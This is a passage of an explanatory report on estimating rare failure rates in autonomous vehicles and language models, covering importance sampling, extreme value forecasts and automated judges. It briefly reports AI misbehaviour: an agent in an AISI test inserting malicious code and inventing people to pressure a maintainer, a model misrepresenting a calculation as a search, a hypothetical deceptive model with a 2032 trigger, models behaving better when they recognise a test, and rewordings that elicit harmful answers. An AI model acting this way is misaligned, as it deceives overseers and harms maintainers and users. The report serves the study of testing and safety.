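| Share × spread | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| Share of tests under the rule | About 50% | About 50% |

With N tests in total, the variance is (Σ Wσ)²/N = 0.0000039/N under the rule. If testers instead divide the tests in proportion to use, the variance is Σ Wσ²/N = 0.0001/N, about 25 times as large. To estimate the failure probability with a standard error of 10% of its value, testers would need about 980,000 tests divided in proportion to use, or about 39,000 under the rule.

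When the rare group's larger spread exactly offsets its smaller share, as it almost does here, the saving is 1/(4π(1 − π)), where π is the rare group's share (Singh, 2026, *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*). That is about 3 times for a share of 10% and 250 times for 0.1%. Testers must still draw cases at random within each group because, as Singh shows, picking "representative" cases by a fixed rule gives no assurance that the estimate is unbiased.

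The 39,000 tests produce a good estimate, but not a guarantee. About 19,000 of them are ordinary and will almost certainly all succeed. By the zero-failure bound, those successes would show only that the ordinary failure rate is below about 1 in 6,400, and that limit alone is higher than the whole system's estimated rate. To rule out a higher rate, a tester needs many more ordinary tests or other evidence that ordinary situations are safe.

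Ordinary tests may be cheap enough to make this practical. In *TS-Neyman* (2026), Morikawa, Pervin and Kim allocate tests of unequal cost in proportion to W × σ divided by the square root of the cost per test. If W × σ is the same for both kinds and an ordinary test costs a hundredth as much as a hard one, testers should run ten times as many ordinary tests.

Testers can also allow for severity by recording the harm done instead of a pass or fail. If failures in one group do ten times as much harm, the spread of that group's outcomes is ten times as large, and its number of tests relative to other groups should rise tenfold too. In the example, the hard group would then receive 91% of the tests. This division is best for estimating average harm, but estimating the failure rate would take three times as many tests as with an even split.

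The rule depends on the spreads, which nobody knows before testing. Testers can estimate them with a small pilot, but a pilot of 50 hard situations has about a 60% chance of producing no failures. The estimated spread would then be zero, and the rule would give the most dangerous group no further tests. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025), a paper on checking medical records, warns of this problem.

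Morikawa and colleagues found that methods that rely on a small pilot can perform more than ten times worse than the ideal division of tests among groups. Their own method draws a plausible spread for each group from the range consistent with the results so far, then runs the next test where that spread would bring the largest gain. A group with few tests has a wide range, so it keeps being tested. On a set of real online comments, the method came within about 8% of the ideal, but it beat giving every group the same number of tests by only 7% to 14%. Equal numbers are therefore a sensible start when testers know little about the groups.

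### Wrong shares and missing groups

The correction depends on knowing how common each group is. If hard situations make up 2% of use instead of the assumed 1%, the true failure probability is about 1 in 5,000, twice the estimate. More tests won't correct this error, because they measure the failure rate within each group, not the group's share of use. Testers can measure those shares using recordings of ordinary trips.

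Leaving out a dangerous group can be worse. Suppose testers build their cases from a list that omits flooded roads, and the car meets one on 1 trip in 1,000 and fails half the time. That adds 1 failure in 2,000 trips, five times the failure rate from everything on the list, and no number of tests from the list would reveal it. But 6,000 situations drawn at random from real trips would have a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. This is a good reason to spend part of the budget on random tests, even though they are inefficient for measuring known risks.

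Testers may also misjudge which situations are hard, since a machine can struggle where a person does not. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test made up only of extreme cases would therefore miss most of the crashes. Ordinary driving can still be safer than the rest. If 97% of driving is ordinary, the remaining 3% would have more than three times the crash rate.

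### Importance sampling

Testers can also change the probability of each individual situation, which is called *importance sampling*. With P(x) again the frequency of situation x in use, and F(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, any other distribution q(x) gives

p = Σ P(x)·F(x) = Σ q(x)·[P(x)/q(x)]·F(x).

The expression on the right is an average over situations drawn from q. The tester therefore draws situations from q, counts each failure as P(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and divides the total by the number of tests. A crash that is 1,000 times more common in the tests than in real traffic counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is right on average as long as every situation in which the system could fail could be drawn from q.

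Its variance is [Σ P(x)²F(x)/q(x) − p²]/N for N tests. The ideal q would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur, and a single test would then give the exact answer, but choosing that q requires already knowing the answer. A poor choice of q can make the estimate much less precise. Because q(x) is in the denominator, a failure that q makes very rare greatly increases the variance.

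For example, suppose a car crashes whenever another driver cuts in sharply or runs a red light, and each of these happens on 1 trip in 10,000. The true crash rate is 1 in 5,000. The tester expects trouble only from cut-ins, so half the tests include a cut-in, but only one in a million includes a driver running a red light. If the tester runs 10,000 tests, there is a 99% chance that nobody runs a red light in any of them. The tester then reports a crash rate of 1 in 10,000, half the true figure, with an apparent error of only 1%. In the remaining 1% of cases, one red-light crash counts as 100 crashes, because red-light running is 100 times rarer in the tests than on the road. This pushes the estimate to about 1 in 100, 50 times too high.

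A common precaution is to mix ordinary cases into q, as *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does for a walking robot that fails about once in 2,800 random runs. If a tenth of the tests come from real use, no failure can count as more than ten failures. In the car example, a red-light crash would push the estimate to about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, although most programmes of 10,000 tests would still miss the crash.

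A good sampling distribution, q, can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) simulates a car braking behind another. Running ten times as many tests reduced the error by a factor of about three with ordinary sampling and nearly ten with importance sampling. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the procedure as finding the likely failure region, targeting it, and certifying the failure probability.

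### Finding failures is not measuring their rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A single failure disproves a claim that a system never fails and shows developers what to repair, but not how often users will encounter the problem.

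*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulator, a car cuts in front of the truck while the program adds errors to the truck's measurement of the car's position. The program is penalised if the truck avoids a collision, though less for a near miss, and it earns more for likely errors than for unlikely ones. The paper compares this method with random errors and with a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, which was repeatedly retrained on the most dangerous runs.

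| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 95% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3% | $0.52 |

The 95% measures how well the program learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck crashes. The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, so the crash rate is probably below 1 in 670 cut-ins of this kind. That figure applies only to the assumed sensor errors, which the researchers set at the limit of a safety requirement and did not measure on a real truck.

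Counting collisions can also overstate the number of distinct problems. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, while the diffusion model found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises evaluations that count similar failures separately, or that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect the real world. It cites an analysis of the CARLA Leaderboard, a simulator benchmark. The benchmark's scoring counted many failures that were not the tested car's fault and missed some types of accident.

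*Red teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave, is also a search. The number of ways a team finds to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot depends on the team's skill and how long it worked, so estimating how often ordinary users would receive such instructions takes other methods. A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if the searchers can show that they would probably have found a serious failure, for example by detecting deliberately planted faults.

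### Speeding up driving tests

Importance sampling can turn a search for failures into an estimate of their probability by weighting each failure to correct for how much more or less likely the search made it. This is hard for long drives because the weight for a whole drive is the product of the weights at every step, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to nearly 14,000. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, note that existing methods did not scale to long sequences of decisions in complex environments.

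*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, was an influential attempt to solve this problem. Feng, Sun and colleagues filled a simulated road with vehicles that drove as people do, and trained a neural network to decide when the most threatening one should make a dangerous move. All the other vehicles kept driving normally, which limited the variation in the importance weights. The network learned only from the dangerous moments, so the researchers discarded more than 99% of the time steps in the highway experiments.

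They counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Ordinary sampling has to produce about 30 crashes to reach that precision, since (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30.

| Setting | Ordinary tests needed | Accelerated tests needed | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
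| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the tracks, a computer added virtual traffic to what a real car sensed, and the car reacted to it. The paper's headline claim that testing can be 1,000 to 100,000 times faster comes from these results.

The best evidence for the method is the 400-metre highway experiment, because the researchers also ran 234 million ordinary simulated tests to check it. The car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated tests, about 20,000 times the true rate of 1.58 in 10 million. After weighting, the estimates from the two methods agreed. The largest speed-ups have no such check, because nobody could run 21 million ordinary tests on a track. Feng and colleagues also found that a more obvious way to train the network made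 crashes more frequent but gave too low an estimate, a problem similar to that of the tester who expected only cut-ins.

Several of the same researchers have since turned the method into a proposed independent safety test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that researchers use widely. One part resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic. The testers graded each case by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers, left out trivial and impossible cases, and chose more cases where the risk was high. They ran every case three times, and one collision meant failing the skill. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It hit no pedestrians in 50 cases on a crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in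 79% of the 33 cases where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere.

The other part measures a crash rate in continuous traffic. Liu and colleagues simulated about 3,500 laps of a small test town and estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, ordinary simulated driving would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles, so this was not a demanding trial of the accelerated method.

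The estimate also shows how much such results depend on the set-up. Feng and colleagues' figures for the same test town imply that their Autoware car would crash about once in 700,000 tests. The two studies used different software versions and traffic models, and their published results do not show how much each difference contributed to the gap between the two crash rates.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on a real track, in ten cases covering two skills, and it passed them all. Even if those cases had been a random sample, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above 26%.

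### Is the simulated traffic realistic?

Weights correct for the testers' choice of situations, but not for errors in the simulator. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as simulated ones, the estimate will include only half the resulting crashes, and more tests will make it more precise without correcting the error.

Liu and colleagues report that their simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence of realism than it appears, because the researchers adjusted how often simulated drivers overlook a nearby vehicle until the simulated crashes resembled the real ones. They had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times. The records also describe crashes among human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

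In these tests, the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, so its collisions resulted from decision-making errors. A complete test would also cover perception errors. Feng and colleagues varied the roads and the traffic but not the weather. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how simulated road users behave and move, and in how often dangerous situations arise in simulation. It proposes using real crashes to guide the simulated ones.

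### How much have the tests covered?

The 14 skills correspond to crash types that made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in one Michigan county in 2021. This gives some idea of coverage, but the list describes how people crash, and a driverless car can fail in new ways. In the traffic test, Autoware sometimes stopped in a roundabout and could not continue, a fault that its developers later fixed.

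That fault appeared only when another vehicle was in a particular position relative to the car. This casts doubt on the skills test's assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. Liu and colleagues use that assumption to calculate how many cases are enough. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out decades ago that software often lacks this continuity.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the share of all possible scenarios that are dangerous for a car, regardless of how often each occurs. This measure does not require large amounts of traffic data, but it cannot replace a crash rate. Suppose one car fails in ten scenarios that each occur once in a million trips, and another fails in a single scenario that occurs once in 1,000 trips. The second car has a smaller share of dangerous scenarios but 100 times as many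 crashes.

Testers can instead keep a separate reliability estimate for each kind of situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, did this for a neural network that finds people in images taken from cars:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
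| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall detection rate does not show the failure in fog. The fog sample includes only 22 people, so the true detection rate in fog could be between about 8% and 45%, but even 45% is well below the average. The operator could forbid use in fog at dawn and dusk, or collect more images before deciding.

Separate estimates for each group need accurate labels. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the fog group, even a small number noticeably raised the fog group's score. The number of groups also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no features create more than a million groups, most of them with no data. The method also cannot be used to identify a situation that nobody has listed.

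The records must also show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions in one set of driving conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log lists only "four failures", an assessor cannot tell how many were missed dangers. The paper shows that even an assessor who tries to interpret such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

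## How can failures too rare to appear in a test be estimated for language models?

Suppose a chatbot answers a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully. On average it will give one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ with p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10⁶. A tester who reads 10,000 answers before release has a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one.

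Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. Ruling out a higher rate takes three million clean answers by the zero-failure bound, and measuring a rate takes more answers than ruling one out. Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million samples. A person or program must also judge every answer.

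### Risky queries and unlucky answers

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. The same query can therefore get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. In the formula p = Σ P(x)·F(x), F(x) is now the probability that the model fails on query x, instead of just 0 or 1.

Two models with the same overall failure rate can need different tests. Suppose model A always fails on 1 query in 10,000 and never on the others, while model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on every query. A tester sends each model 1,000 different queries, ten times each. The tester has a 63% chance of seeing model B fail but only a 10% chance with model A, because model A gives the same result each time a query is repeated. Model A's developer can look for the bad queries and fix them. This won't work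 for model B, because every query carries the same risk, and anyone who repeats a question often enough will eventually get a harmful answer.

Most safety tests take only one or a few answers to each of many queries. Angell and colleagues measured how much this misses. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. For each request to each model, they compared the answer made by choosing the most likely token at each step with 10,000 answers drawn at random. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

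| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts every request that produced at least one bad answer in 10,000, so it is not a failure rate. But a popular service may well receive the same request thousands of times. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when each request was answered once, but were ten percentage points apart after repeated sampling.

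### Sampling from a less safe variant

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes too much computation for routine use. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, drawing answers from a less safe variant of the model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant.

For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the variant are harmful, and each of those 50 is 1,000 times more likely under the variant than under the original model. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is then 50 × (1/1,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 answers from the original instead would have only a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

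The reweighted estimates generally matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which the researchers tested with 20 leading questions each. However, the comparison on harmful requests excluded those for which none of 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the method is accurate for rates far below 1 in 10,000, although some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. As with any importance sampling, the estimate will usually be too low if the variant rarely produces one kind of harmful answer. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which most companies keep private.

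This line of work goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton studied risk across queries in very small models by estimating how often a random input would make one particular token the model's first choice. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

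In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) have since estimated the probability of similarly rare events in whole answers, down to 1 in a billion for repeated answers to a fixed prompt. Their method was easiest to check when the event was the appearance of certain tokens. In that setting, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated runs came within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. This is impressive for such rare events, but the largest model had 2.6 billion parameters, and a failure such as "the agent deleted important data" is harder to define than the presence of a token.

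*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works towards severe failures in stages, so it doesn't need the model's weights. A program sends random prompts, keeps those with the worst responses, and generates similar prompts that do at least as badly. If three stages each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final group produces severe failures, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. The prompts came from a mathematical rule for combining tokens rather than from users, so they describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the failure will occur in use.

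### Forecasting the worst query

An accurate estimate of how often a model fails on one query is a poor guide to how often it fails on similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without designing the rewordings to trick the model being tested. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. A million users will phrase their questions in more ways than any test set contains, so testers need to know how likely the worst of those queries is to produce a harmful answer.

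In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test to the worst in a much larger deployment. They first measure each test query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.

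The next step relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It shows that the largest values in big samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line when ψ is high:

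ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of n queries, the worst should be roughly the one that only a share 1/n exceeds. Setting the left side to ln(1/n) and solving gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the worst has 1 in 10,000. Drawing a line through these two points, instead of fitting one to all ten, gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. Each tenfold increase in queries then raises the score by 0.405.

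| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (observed) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

So a model that looked safe on every test query would be expected to meet a query on which it fails about once in 15 attempts. The forecast depends heavily on a few results. If the worst test query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18%, ten times as high. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

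The same line gives the share of queries that exceed a chosen danger level. In this example, about 1 query in 2.6 million would elicit the behaviour at least 10% of the time. Jones and colleagues find the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment by drawing an elicitation probability for each of the n queries and calculating 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). That chance can be high even when every query looks safe. For example, 100,000 queries with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

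Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models by making forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checking them against much larger sets. They compared it with a simpler forecast that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest. The table shows the average errors for requests for dangerous information, measured on a logarithmic scale and converted to factors.

| Forecast | Extreme value method | Bell curve |
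|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query | 47 times too high or low | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a danger level | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 times | 330 times |

The extreme value forecast of the worst query came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and underestimates are the dangerous errors. An average error of a factor of 47 is too large to support a claim that a model meets a strict numerical target. The forecasts are more useful for showing developers which failures are likely to appear as use grows.

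Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate it quickly. The same information in different words counted as safe. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term, the average error in the worst-query forecast was only a factor of about 1.5. Better estimates for each query, like those of Angell and colleagues, could make this more realistic test practical. None of the simulated deployments exceeded 500,000 queries, so forecasts for billions of queries remain untested.

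### Do future queries resemble the test queries?

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. OpenAI researchers examined a similar assumption in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, removed identifying details, and had its successor write the next answer. They used the share of bad answers to predict the successor's failure rates, then compared the predictions with the rates observed after release.

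Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The researchers expected 1.7 answers per 100,000 to involve using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but found 35.2. The simulation had not reproduced the conditions of real use, and without that problem the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked explained little of the error. On average, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor, but they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half.

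These results support using recent conversations to predict fairly common failures in the next version of a similar product. They do not cover a model that attracts new uses because it can suddenly do new things. The method also can't find very rare failures by itself, since a million conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

Another advantage of using real conversations, rather than queries that testers write, is that a model is less likely to identify them as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it classified 5.4% of those from real use as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, all its scores will be too low, including the highest ones used for the forecast.

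### When false alarms outnumber failures

Nobody can read millions of answers, so these methods usually rely on an automatic judge. Its errors matter far more when failures are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who measure harmful posts on Pinterest, give the relation

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ),

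where θ is the true rate, r is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.

Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 0.01%, or 100, are harmful. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,090 |

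The measured rate is 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false alarms. If a safety update halved the number of harmful answers, the measured rate would fall only to 0.104%, so the improvement could easily go unnoticed.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result with θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f), which here gives 0.01% again. But a small error in f can make the estimate very inaccurate. If the tester believes f is 0.09%, the estimate is 0.021%, about twice the true rate, and if the tester believes it is 0.11%, the estimate is negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the uncertainty about the judge in the confidence interval. In this example, people would have to check about 400,000 harmless answers to reduce the standard error from that uncertainty to roughly half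 the true rate.

It takes people much less work to check only the 1,090 flagged answers. They would find the 90 real failures, and dividing by the judge's 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 100. This removes the false alarms but still depends on knowing how many failures the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-service agents that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people found. If a judge catches a random fifth of failures, 3,000 answers without a flag support an upper limit on the failure rate of only 1 in 200, instead of the 1 in 1,000 they would support if it caught every failure. If the judge never recognises some kind of failure, the absence of flags sets no limit on how often that kind occurs.

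False alarms can also distort the results from a less safe variant. In the earlier example, a harmful answer counted as a thousandth of a failure. A harmless refusal that the judge wrongly flags counts as more than one failure on average, because the variant refuses less often than the original. One such mistake among the 500 answers raises the estimate by at least 0.2 percentage points on average, which is 20 times the true rate.

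The experiment with 10,000 answers per request has a related weakness, because a judge that wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if none of the answers were harmful. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers, if false alarms were spread evenly. It may have made more errors on the other models, which word their refusals differently.

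### Failures outside the pattern

A forecast from the ten worst test queries also assumes that the causes of failure in those queries are the ones that matter at a larger scale. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with how language models improve steadily with more training, which is a reason to try the pattern but doesn't prove that it holds. In their experiment with whole answers, many but not all of the highest elicitation probabilities followed the expected line.

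The pattern would not hold if there were a separate, rarer cause of failure. Suppose the model in the worked forecast also fails every time a query contains a certain phrase, and 1 query in 50,000 contains it. There would be a 98% chance that none of the 1,000 test queries contained the phrase, in which case the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1.7%. But there would be an 86% chance that at least one of those 100,000 queries contained the phrase and made the model fail.

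Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of today's queries would reveal the failure, and from 2032 it would no longer be rare. He therefore thinks methods that examine a model's internal workings are more promising than those that look only at its answers.

Developers might also be able to make failures more predictable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training a system so that a forecast from a small set of tasks matches the system's worst behaviour on a larger set. This could make Jones and colleagues' method more dependable, but the training can only reward predictable behaviour on the tasks it includes.

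### Users who adapt

The forecasts treat each query as an independent draw, but people who want a harmful answer learn from their failures. Someone who asked Phi-4 the original question about xenophobia would need about a million attempts, on average, to get a harmful answer, but only about five with the worst rewording. Rewording also affected Llama-3.1-8B. When Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests, the model answered 11% of the requests harmfully at least once in their original form and 61% in their worst rewording.

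An attacker may therefore succeed even when a forecast based on ordinary conversations is low. To estimate how far an automated attacker would get with a larger budget, testers can make a separate forecast from the queries it writes. Jones and colleagues used such forecasts to predict which of two attacking models would find the more dangerous query on the same budget. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time. These forecasts assume that the attacker keeps using the same strategy, but a person can change strategy as soon as one fails.

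## What can be done when the test itself could cause harm?

Sampling and forecasting help testers learn more from each test run, but they don't make a dangerous run safer. Testers can replace the real situation with a safer one, though every replacement leaves some questions unanswered.

### What a test can harm

A test can harm the people who take part. A patient in a trial of diagnostic software, for example, may go untreated because the software misses a tumour. A test can also harm bystanders. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

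Testing an AI agent, which carries out many steps on a computer without a person directing each one, can damage systems unrelated to the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered this in July 2026 while testing agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

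Some tests produce dangerous knowledge even when nothing goes wrong. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) changed a program that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it searched for them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The list was a hazard even though the researchers made none of the chemicals.

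### Substitutes, from safest to most realistic

| Substitute | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old records | What the system would have decided in situations that really occurred | What would have happened after a different decision |
| Simulation | How a whole sequence of actions plays out, including crashes | Effects that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
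| Harmless proxy task | Whether a model has some of the skills that a dangerous act requires | Whether it could complete the dangerous act |
| Isolated replica | What an agent does to working copies of real systems | How outside people and services would respond |
| Shadow testing | What the system decides on today's live inputs | What its decisions would have caused |
| Supervised trial | Effects on real people and surroundings | How much harm would occur without the supervisor |

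Replaying a recording works well for testing a single decision, but less well for testing what follows from it. Suppose new driving software is given an old recording and brakes when the original driver did not. If it slows the car by 4 metres per second every second, then after two seconds the car should be 8 metres behind its position in the recording. The recorded images no longer show what its cameras would see, so the tester needs a simulator to continue, and the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

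A proxy task replaces a dangerous goal with a harmless one that needs similar skills. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a meaningless piece of data, the flag. For biological and chemical weapons, testers can use multiple-choice questions about related knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and excludes questions that were too sensitive to publish.

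Some stages of a dangerous project may have no harmless proxy. Suppose a project has five stages, and a model succeeds 90% of the time on proxies for four of them. If the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Its chance of completing the whole project could be anywhere from zero to 66%, depending on the untested stage. High scores can therefore support restricting the model as a precaution, but they do not prove that it is dangerous. Low scores are reassuring only if the proxies are no harder than the real stages and the model is trying to succeed.

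In supervised trials, the system runs in its real surroundings while a person watches and can take over. This protects people only if the supervisor notices a problem and reacts in time. The supervisor in the Uber car had been looking at a phone. A supervisor might also need two seconds to react, and a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 27 metres in that time. Trials should therefore begin in conditions where a late intervention would still prevent harm, such as at low speed.

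### The outcomes that shadow testing loses

*Shadow testing* means running a system on live inputs and recording its outputs without acting on them. Hospitals call this a "silent trial". The system's decisions cannot hurt anyone, but nobody sees what effects they would have had.

For any decision, it is possible to observe what happens if somebody acts or what happens if nobody does, but not both. Salako and Muhammad discuss this problem for a safety monitor in a driverless car. If nobody intervenes, later recordings can show whether the car's planned move was safe, but if somebody brakes and the car stops safely, that does not show that braking was necessary.

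Suppose a braking system runs in the shadow of a human driver for 10,000 decisions, and no collision occurs.

| Shadow system | Human driver | Decisions | What the record shows |
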